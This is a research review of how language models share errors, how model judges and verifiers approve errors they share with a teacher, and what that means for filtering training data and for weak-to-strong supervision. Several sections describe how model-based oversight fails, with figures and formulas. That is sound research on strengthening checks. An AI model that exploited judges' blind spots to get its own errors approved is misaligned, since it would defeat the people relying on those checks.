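Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong option. They used recorded answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair of models matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten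 options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

These figures measure how similar two models' errors are when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong on the same question. Random picking is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and models tend to favor certain answer letters. To account for letter preferences, Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions and used the rate at which they still matched as the baseline. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 of them and chose the same wrong option on 10, or 71%, compared with a baseline of 38%. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar, while the excess for Claude Opus 4.7 could have been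 chance. The samples are small, and Ding warns that a few questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, which would make models that answered correctly appear to share an error.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the Hugging Face questions, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they were unrelated. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models, while a shared company added only 2.2 points.

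Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They wanted a score that accurate models would not get merely for both being right, and that would use the probabilities a model assigns to all the options. Let $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ be the probabilities that two models give to option $o$ of question $x$, and let $D$ be the set of questions. The observed agreement and the similarity score are:

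$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o),\qquad \kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. The score is 0 for such a pair and 1 for a pair that always agrees. For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree on 65% of the questions by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is 0.42.

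Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. The difficulty of the questions probably explains little of this trend. It could explain the trend if more accurate models missed only hard questions and models tended to make the same mistakes on those, but similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

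### Panels of judges

Kohli measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of nine model judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

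All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Even unanimous agreement was weak evidence that a label was correct, since 9.1% of the 319 unanimous labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

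Many of these items are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not share. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. Groups of ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, assuming the annotators are interchangeable. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46.

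Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.44 when the judges came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all of judges from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

Newer models show much the same pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen also gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, from GPT-5.5 down to small open models. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%, so pairwise correlations can understate how often a whole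 panel fails. Seventeen is a small count, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. Where the failures are real, voting could not have produced the right answer, because none of the 67 models gave it.

### How judges treat answers like their own

When a model judges another model's answer, it approves errors that it shares. Kim and colleagues showed this by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Models got credit for repeating the judge's mistakes and lost credit for correct answers where the judge was wrong. The judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

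Goel and colleagues tested judging more directly by having 39 models write free-text answers to 8,707 questions and asking nine judge models to mark each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Judges approved more answers from models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, approved 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

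A judge might accept many wrong answers simply because it is lenient with every model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates leniency from shared error, using medical questions about images. Six models answered the questions, and each then judged all the wrong answers from all six. After adjustment for each judge's leniency and how convincing each answering model's errors were, every judge was still more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors.

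In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from judging their own answers, more from a judge in the same family, and most from a judge in another family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a further check because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

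Using a judge from another model family seems to help more in this study than Kohli's correlations would suggest. The tasks differ, however, and a preference for familiar reasoning could affect only the judges in Lu and colleagues' study. Those judges evaluated whole solutions that other models had written, while Kohli's panel labeled sentence pairs that none of its members had written.

The same problem can distort the evaluation of the finished student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favor students trained on data from a related teacher. The teacher and the judge may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or both may belong to the same family. A student that inherits its teacher's errors can therefore score well with a judge prone to the same errors.

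### What a student gains from a teacher with different errors

Differences between models also matter in training. Goel and colleagues first trained four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each task. These teachers then labeled examples for three larger students, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers use this design, called weak-to-strong generalization, to study whether a student can surpass a weaker teacher. The 12 teacher-student pairs and 15 language tasks made 180 training runs.

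| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students ended up 3.3 points more accurate than the teachers that had labeled their data. They gained more on tasks where the two models' initial errors were less alike, and the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Adjusting for the initial difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity seems to matter, but less than it first appears.

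To find where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues split the test questions by whether the teacher was right and whether a student trained on correct labels was right. When the teacher was wrong and that student was right, a student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it often avoided the teacher's errors. When the teacher was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, it was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also learned things from the teacher that correct labels had not taught the other student. These tasks have short answers, and the training objective gave weight to the student's own confident predictions. Ordinary SFT on long responses doesn't give weight to those predictions, so the student may copy more of the teacher's errors.

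### The rate of false agreement

The correlation between two models' errors doesn't by itself determine how many false claims both will accept, because that also depends on how often each is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two influences. Among false claims only, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement, at which both accept the same false claim, is:

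$$\text{FA}=p_1p_2+\rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the covariance of the errors. Two models can't share more errors than the better one makes, so the shared error rate is at most the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$. It also can't fall below zero or below $p_1+p_2-1$. If one model accepts 70% of the false claims and another accepts 60%, at least 30% of the claims must be accepted by both.

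Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the weaker model makes every error the better one makes, this rises to 5%, ten times as high, though neither model's accuracy has changed. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, it is about 2.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlation and false agreement for 15 open models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on true and false claims from five datasets. They compared model families using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its text. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to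 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The change was small because correlation accounted for only about half of the false agreement. The probes erred on roughly a fifth of the claims, and by the formula, even independent errors at that rate would coincide on about 4% of false claims. A modest reduction in correlation therefore lowered false agreement by only about one percentage point.

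Correlation accounts for more of the false agreement between models when the models are more accurate. If two models each accept only 2% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.04% of false claims. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 0.75%, so almost all of the false agreement comes from correlation. The same reduction in correlation, to 0.26, lowers false agreement to 0.55%, or by about a quarter. The finding that changing families hardly helps may therefore not hold for very accurate teachers and judges.

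### Finding shared errors without labels

Calculating false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues show that a developer without that knowledge can still prove that two models share some errors. They pair each claim with its opposite, as one might pair "Oslo is north of Rome" with "Oslo is south of Rome", and ask each model about the two claims separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false claim. If two models both do this for the same pair, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower than that.

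For example, suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other four, both accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip. Nobody can recognize a shared flip from the verdicts alone, because two models that are right about a pair also accept one claim and reject the other.

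The floor therefore detects inconsistency but misses misconceptions that both models hold consistently. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text outputs were false, while the floor was only 2% to 11%. These figures are medians across the pairs of models, corrected for models that tend to say yes to everything. To use the method on instruction data, a developer would also have to write an opposite for each claim in a response, and the guarantee fails if both claims in a pair are true.

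### What survives a filter

An example with invented numbers shows how shared errors affect training data. A teacher writes 10,000 answers, of which 20% are wrong, and a judge keeps 95% of the correct ones. The table compares a judge that keeps 10% of the wrong answers with one that keeps 60% because it tends to make the same errors as the teacher.

| | Judge passes 10% of errors | Judge passes 60% of errors |
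|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | 7,600 | 7,600 |
| Wrong answers kept | 200 | 1,200 |
| All answers kept | 7,800 | 8,800 |
| Share of kept answers that are wrong | 2.6% | 13.6% |

The developer sees only how many answers the judge approves. The worse judge approves 88% and the better one 78%, so the teacher looks more accurate when the worse judge checks its answers.

Filtering also changes which errors remain. Suppose that 1,250 of the teacher's 2,000 errors are falsehoods that both models learned and the other 750 are slips of the teacher alone. If the judge passes 90% of the shared falsehoods and 10% of the slips, it keeps 1,125 falsehoods and 75 slips, which add up to the 1,200 wrong answers in the table. Shared falsehoods were 63% of the errors before filtering and are 94% afterwards. In general:

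$$\frac{\text{shared errors kept}}{\text{other errors kept}}=\frac{\text{shared errors written}}{\text{other errors written}}\times\frac{\text{pass rate for shared errors}}{\text{pass rate for other errors}}$$

Here the judge passes shared falsehoods at nine times the rate of slips, so filtering raises the ratio of shared falsehoods to slips from 1.7 to 15. A second judge with the same pass rates would lower the share of wrong answers only from 13.6% to 12.4%, and 99% of the remaining errors would be shared falsehoods. Slips tend to be random and shared falsehoods systematic, so a student model's filtered training data may contain fewer errors overall but a much higher proportion of systematic ones.

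### Checks by execution and proof

To catch shared errors, a developer needs a check that doesn't depend on the models' judgments. For some tasks, a program can do this by comparing the final answer with a known one, running code against tests, or checking a formal proof. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such checks. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If these rates applied to the teacher in the example, 9.1% of the data kept by the model judge would be wrong, compared with none of the data kept by the rule-based checker.

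Rule-based checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In a test on general science questions, they recognized only 35% to 58% of the correct answers. Rejecting correct answers usually harms training data less than accepting wrong ones, but it can remove whole kinds of valid response.

Tests for code more often fail by accepting wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. If a teacher model treats "at most ten" as "fewer than ten" when writing both a program and its tests, the wrong program will pass. Tests written by models can also reject correct programs. In one study of software repairs, 61.9% of model-written tests were defective and rejected the correct repair.

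A formal proof is the strongest of these checks, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid steps. But as Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the original problem. In one system, a model translated answers into formal statements and then proved them, and about 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong. If a teacher and a translator misread the problem in the same way, the proof can be valid even though the answer is wrong.

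Much instruction data can't be checked by any of these methods. Lu and colleagues found that judging helps most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku grid. Judging helps least with factual questions, because recognizing a wrong date takes the same knowledge as supplying the right one. For those questions, as for medical or legal advice, somebody who knows the subject has to read some of the answers.

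### How many answers people need to read

People can't read a million answers, but they can measure the judge's reliability by checking a sample. In the filtering example, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen answers that the judge approved would expect to find about 3 errors with the better judge and 14 with the worse one. The sample should come from the approved answers because the student learns from those, and the shared errors are concentrated there.

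Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) validated a judge in this way in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. Legal experts scored answers without knowing which model had written them, and the judge's ranking of the models closely matched theirs. The researchers then used the judge on a larger scale and found that only about half of the legal provisions cited in the answers were correct. However, a judge that ranks models well can still be wrong about the individual answers a filter needs it to assess.

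Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if a judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction for the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Estimating an overall error rate takes far fewer items than finding a rare kind of error. If a particular kind affects a share $q$ of the data, the probability that $n$ random items contain none of it is $(1-q)^n$. To have a probability of at least $1-\delta$ of seeing one or more, a reviewer needs:

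$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For a 95% chance, this is roughly $3/q$.

| Share of data affected | Items for a 95% chance | Items for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The clinician who read 60 items for Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues therefore had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a given kind of error if it affected 5% of the data, but only a 45% chance if it affected 1%. In a dataset of a million answers, an error affecting 0.1% appears a thousand times, and a reviewer who reads 300 items will probably miss it.

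These numbers are minimums because they assume the reviewer recognizes every error. A reviewer who notices only half of the errors needs to read about twice as many items. A single wrong answer also looks like an isolated slip until the reviewer finds a similar one. For a 95% chance of seeing at least three examples of an error that affects 1% of the data, a reviewer has to read about 630 items, compared with 299 for at least one example.

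Systematic errors are easier to find for someone who knows which prompts to check. Suppose that 2% of the prompts ask about drug doses for children and that half of the answers to them are wrong, so the error affects 1% of the data. A reviewer reading a random sample needs 299 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these wrong answers. A pharmacist who suspects the problem and reads only answers about children's doses needs five.

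## When a student averages errors out and when it copies them

A judge that tends to make the same errors as the teacher leaves mostly systematic errors in the training data. A student is least likely to average these errors out, because the SFT loss trains it to reproduce patterns that recur in the data.

Take all the prompts that the student treats as one kind, $c$. Let $q(y\mid c)$ be the share of them to which the teacher gives answer $y$, and let $p(y\mid c)$ be the probability the student assigns to that answer. With unlimited data, the average loss on these prompts is:

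$$-\sum_y q(y\mid c)\log p(y\mid c)=-\sum_y q(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)+\sum_y q(y\mid c)\log\frac{q(y\mid c)}{p(y\mid c)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the teacher. The second, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative and is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's frequencies, errors included. This is true for both whole responses and single tokens.

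### Two datasets with the same error rate

Suppose that a teacher writes short answers and 20% of them are wrong. In the first dataset the errors are random: on every kind of prompt, the right answer appears 80% of the time and ten different wrong answers appear 2% of the time each. In the second, the teacher is always right on four fifths of the prompts and always wrong on a recognizable fifth, such as requests to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, where it never subtracts 32. A student that has learned the teacher's distribution perfectly has the following accuracy:

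| How the student answers | Random errors | Errors on one fifth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives its most likely answer | 100% | 80% |
| Samples at temperature 0.5 | 99.4% | 80% |
| Samples from its distribution | 80% | 80% |

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which makes rare answers much rarer. Lowering the temperature has no effect for the second dataset, because there the student gives the wrong answer a probability of 1.

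The student that always gives its most likely answer can tolerate many random errors. If the teacher were right only 10% of the time and gave each of the ten wrong answers 9% of the time, this student would still be right every time. But it can do worse than its teacher. If the teacher makes the Fahrenheit mistake on only 60% of the conversions, the teacher's overall accuracy is 88%, while the student still scores 80%.

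Whether an error has a systematic effect also depends on the student. If the faulty fifth of the prompts shares a feature that the student cannot detect, the student treats those prompts like any others, and the correct majority outweighs the errors.

### What a real student adds

Real students have limited data, and they already know a lot before fine-tuning. Suppose this knowledge counts as much as $m$ training examples, 90% of them with the right answer and 10% with the teacher's wrong one. After $n$ more examples, all with the wrong answer, the student gives the right one a probability of $0.9m/(m+n)$. This stays above one half while $n<0.8m$, so if $m$ is 1,000, it takes more than 800 bad examples to change the student's answer. Fine-tuning has no fixed $m$, but the calculation shows why prior knowledge can protect a student from a rare systematic error and fail against a common one.

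Prior knowledge doesn't help where the student already makes the same mistake as the labels. *SIMIT* (2026), on vision-language models that train on examples they generate themselves, measures this overlap with $\delta=\operatorname{Cov}(L,M)/\operatorname{Var}(M)$, where $L$ is the error in the labels and $M$ is the model's own error. If both are recorded as 0 or 1, $\delta$ is the rate of wrong labels on items the model gets wrong minus the rate on items it gets right. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of items. If a source mislabels 20% of both groups, $\delta$ is 0. Another source could have the same overall error rate but mislabel 80% of the items the model gets wrong and 5% of the rest. Its $\delta$ is 0.75, and training on its labels mostly confirms the model's mistakes.

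Limited capacity also makes random errors harder for a student to copy than systematic ones, because it has to memorize random errors one by one, while a single rule covers a systematic error. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which training only a small number of added parameters was more robust than training the whole model when 20% to 60% of labels were wrong, probably because it leaves less room for memorization.

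The length of training matters for a similar reason. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so a developer who stops training early can keep the patterns and avoid many of the exceptions. But a systematic error is itself a pattern, so the student may learn it early.

### Errors a student can predict

OpenAI researchers tested much of this in 2023, with models that are now old. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned large models from the GPT-4 family on labels written by smaller ones. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a weak teacher as a stand-in for the people. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

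$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on teacher's labels}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would have without the teacher's errors. In Goel and colleagues' study, students scored 3.3 points higher than their teachers, which was 46% of the gap. In Burns and colleagues' study, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on 22 language classification tasks. On predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

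To find out how the kind of error affects the gain, Burns and colleagues ran a simplified experiment on science questions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for each question. The teacher classifiers used only some of the features and the students used more, so a student could reproduce its teacher's answers exactly. The teachers learned from 10,000 correctly labeled questions and then labeled 13,000 more for the students.

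The students were hardly more accurate than these teachers, and they agreed with the teachers far more often than the teachers were right. The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the teachers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features. The students recovered roughly the accuracy this teacher had before the flips, so they had averaged out the random errors but copied the teacher's own.

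Burns and colleagues saw similar differences when they fine-tuned whole models on sets of labels with equal error rates. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, students quickly picked up the errors. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. With real labels from a weaker model, students often improved at first and then began to copy the teacher's errors, sometimes before they had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Developers can't normally find that moment, because recognizing it requires correct labels.

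In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions had raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but in this test PGR reached only 0.05 with the same term.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, since a sufficiently capable model could become very good at predicting what its teacher would say.

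### Experiments since 2023

Models trained from scratch allow a cleaner comparison of random and systematic errors. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) included each mathematics problem twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some versions the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in others they all followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov then measured the probability the model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%.

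| Errors in the training text | Share for the correct solution, models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| Wrong answer determined by a digit in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |

So the models slightly favored the correct solution when the errors were random, but didn't favor it when the errors were consistent. The correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong one in the training text, so the figures in the last row don't mean that the models preferred the falsehood. They may reflect lower confidence in general.

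The type of error made more difference to the written answers of a smaller model, with 86 million parameters. When it always chose its most likely next token, it solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. This is as the two-dataset example would suggest, because random errors divide the wrong half of the probability among many answers, while consistent errors put it on one. The frequency of the false rule also mattered. When 80% of the solutions followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

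Krestnikov first reported a stronger preference for truth after comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one. When the errors vary, a model that merely matches frequencies also favors the correct solution in that comparison, so Krestnikov withdrew several of the original claims. The result for one consistent error rule also remains unexplained. The rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and the models gave the correct solution more than half of the probability.

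These models learned everything from the contradictory text, whereas a fine-tuned student starts with knowledge of its own. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the researchers fine-tuned three older models with 20%, 30% or 40% random errors. For sentiment classification, they switched positive and negative labels. For question answering and translation, they replaced the right answer with one taken at random from elsewhere in the data. The results for two of the models were:

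| Task and measure | Model | No errors | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, accuracy | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Question answering, F1 | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, BLEU | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

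Random errors can do harm when data is limited. With 40% of the labels switched, Qwen2 scored 57.7% on sentiment, below both the 60% accuracy of its labels and its own 70% before fine-tuning. Averaging is hardest with two labels, because every error falls on the same wrong answer and the right one leads by only 60 to 40. The translation errors were scattered over thousands of unrelated sentences and cost these two models at most about two points of BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference translation. But the errors in question answering were scattered too, and they did far more damage, so the number of different wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. Llama-2's recovery between 30% and 40% errors suggests that the scores also vary a good deal from run to run.

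This study doesn't include systematic errors. It cites an earlier experiment in which BERT, a 2018 language model, withstood artificial random errors but did much worse with realistic ones that depended on the text's content.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compares random and systematic errors in reinforcement learning, where a student trains on its own attempts and a program called a verifier scores them. In one test, a student trained with a perfect verifier scored 85.6%, and one whose verifier accepted a random 20% of wrong answers scored 84.0%. When the verifier instead accepted wrong numbers that were close to the right one, the score fell to 66.9%. Another faulty verifier accepted answers that contained the word "python". This didn't harm one student, because it never wrote the word during training and so never received the false reward. In SFT, by contrast, the student trains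 on the teacher's wrong answers whether or not it would have written them itself.

There is growing evidence that students can learn from long mathematical solutions with wrong answers. Yu and colleagues found that training on such solutions stayed competitive when they changed the teacher and the way it generated solutions. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) found that students trained on all of a teacher's solutions did better than those trained only on solutions with correct final answers. The paper also cites work in which shuffling or deleting the steps of a solution did more harm than a wrong final answer. One explanation is that the mistakes differ from problem to problem while the sound steps recur. Another is that filtering by final answer discards many of the harder problems.

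None of these experiments compares random with systematic errors at equal rates in SFT on long responses, the comparison that matters most for instruction data. Most also measure accuracy only on the student's training task, so they would not detect misbehavior broader than the errors themselves.

### Why a student can do better than its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie the student's gain to its disagreement with the teacher. They consider tasks with numerical answers and measure the distance $d$ between two models as their average squared difference. For a student trained on the teacher's answers, they prove that:

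$$d(\text{student},\text{truth})\le d(\text{teacher},\text{truth})-d(\text{student},\text{teacher})$$

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.05 after training, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The proof represents each function the student could learn as a point in a region. The region must contain the truth and be convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The teacher may lie outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. At that point, the directions toward the teacher and toward the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step toward the truth would also bring the student closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

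The student discards the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent. If it can reproduce the teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain. This is consistent with what Burns and colleagues found with their linear classifiers, and with Goel and colleagues' finding that students gained more from teachers whose errors differed from their own.

The result is useful because a developer can measure disagreement without any correct answers. But disagreement indicates a gain only if the student can represent the truth, or come close to it, since a student that is bad at the task also disagrees with its teacher. The proof also assumes squared error and a convex region, which is realistic when developers train only a model's last layer but not when they fine-tune the whole model. Charikar and colleagues prove another version for limited data and a student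 that can only approximate the truth, with extra error terms that shrink as the data grows and the approximation improves.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) identifies three mechanisms by which a student loses some of its teacher's errors in simple models. The first two concern ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features and penalizes large weights so that the model doesn't fit noise.

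In the first mechanism, the teacher fitted some of the noise in its data because its penalty was too small, and the student's penalty makes up for this. Suppose a single weight has a true value of 1, and the teacher's estimate of it has a random error with variance 0.25. A student whose penalty shrinks the estimate by a fifth has an expected squared error of $0.2^2+0.8^2\times0.25=0.20$, compared with the teacher's 0.25. If the teacher had already shrunk its estimate by a fifth, which is the best amount here, any further shrinking would make it worse. Moniri and Hassani prove more generally that a student can't beat a teacher whose penalty was at or above the best value. If the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with more examples than features can always beat it by using a suitably small penalty, but a student with fewer examples than features can do so only under further conditions.

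In the second mechanism, the student's penalty suits the task better than the teacher's. It might penalize irrelevant features heavily and relevant ones lightly, perhaps because of better pretraining. Such a student can beat even a teacher with the best possible uniform penalty. In the third mechanism, which concerns small neural networks, the task has an easy part specific to it and a hard part shared with many other tasks. The teacher learns only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the teacher's answers and already knows the hard part from pretraining. This is probably closest to what happens when a large language model learns a format or a task from a weaker one.

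Training a student on more of its teacher's answers doesn't always help. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study teachers that rely on misleading cues, as when a classifier tells cows from camels partly by whether the background is grass or sand. In their mathematical model, the student always surpasses the teacher, given enough labels, if unusual backgrounds are as common in the teacher's training data as in the images it labels for the student. If the two rates differ, the student may not surpass the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference. In tests on images, Liu and colleagues improved the results by training the student a second time, only on the examples where it was most confident. It is unclear whether this would work for text, and a student that has confidently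 learned a falsehood would keep it.

### Using the teacher to predict the student's mistakes

The usual procedure asks the teacher for answers and trains the student to match them. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, propose having the teacher estimate the student's errors instead. Their method needs a set of source inputs with correct, though possibly noisy, answers, and a set of target inputs without answers, on which the student should do well. The "teacher" is a fitting procedure that developers run again in every round, rather than a finished model. With numerical answers, a round has four steps:

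1. Compute the student's residual on each source input, which is its prediction minus the correct answer.
2. Fit the teacher to these residuals, so that it learns to predict the student's error from the input.
3. Use the fitted teacher to estimate the student's error on each target input.
4. Subtract a fraction of the estimated error from the student's current predictions on the target inputs, and refit the student to the results.

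The rounds continue until the student stops changing. The student's own penalty for complexity applies in every refit and keeps it from chasing noise.

Suppose the teacher always predicts half of the true value. For a true value of 100, a student that matches the teacher learns 50 and stays there. With the residual method, a student that starts at 0 has a residual of −100. The teacher estimates it at −50, and subtracting that estimate moves the student to 50. The next residual is −50, the teacher estimates −25, and the student moves to 75. After ten rounds it is at 99.9. The teacher is as biased as before, but its estimate reaches zero only when the student's error does. If the teacher could not detect a pattern at all, its estimate for that pattern would be zero from the start, and the student's error would remain.

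Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the difference between the two methods can be permanent. Their theorem concerns kernel ridge regression, a form of ridge regression that can fit curved relationships. The teacher has a fixed penalty $\lambda$, which biases it by shrinking its predictions, while the student may choose its penalty freely. Let $n$ be the number of source examples, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in their answers, and $R$ a limit on the size of the true function. For suitable inputs and kernels, and enough source examples, the worst-case errors satisfy:

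$$\text{residual method}\le c_0R^2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{nR^2}\right)^{\frac{2\beta}{2\alpha+1}},\qquad \text{matching}\ge c_1R^2$$

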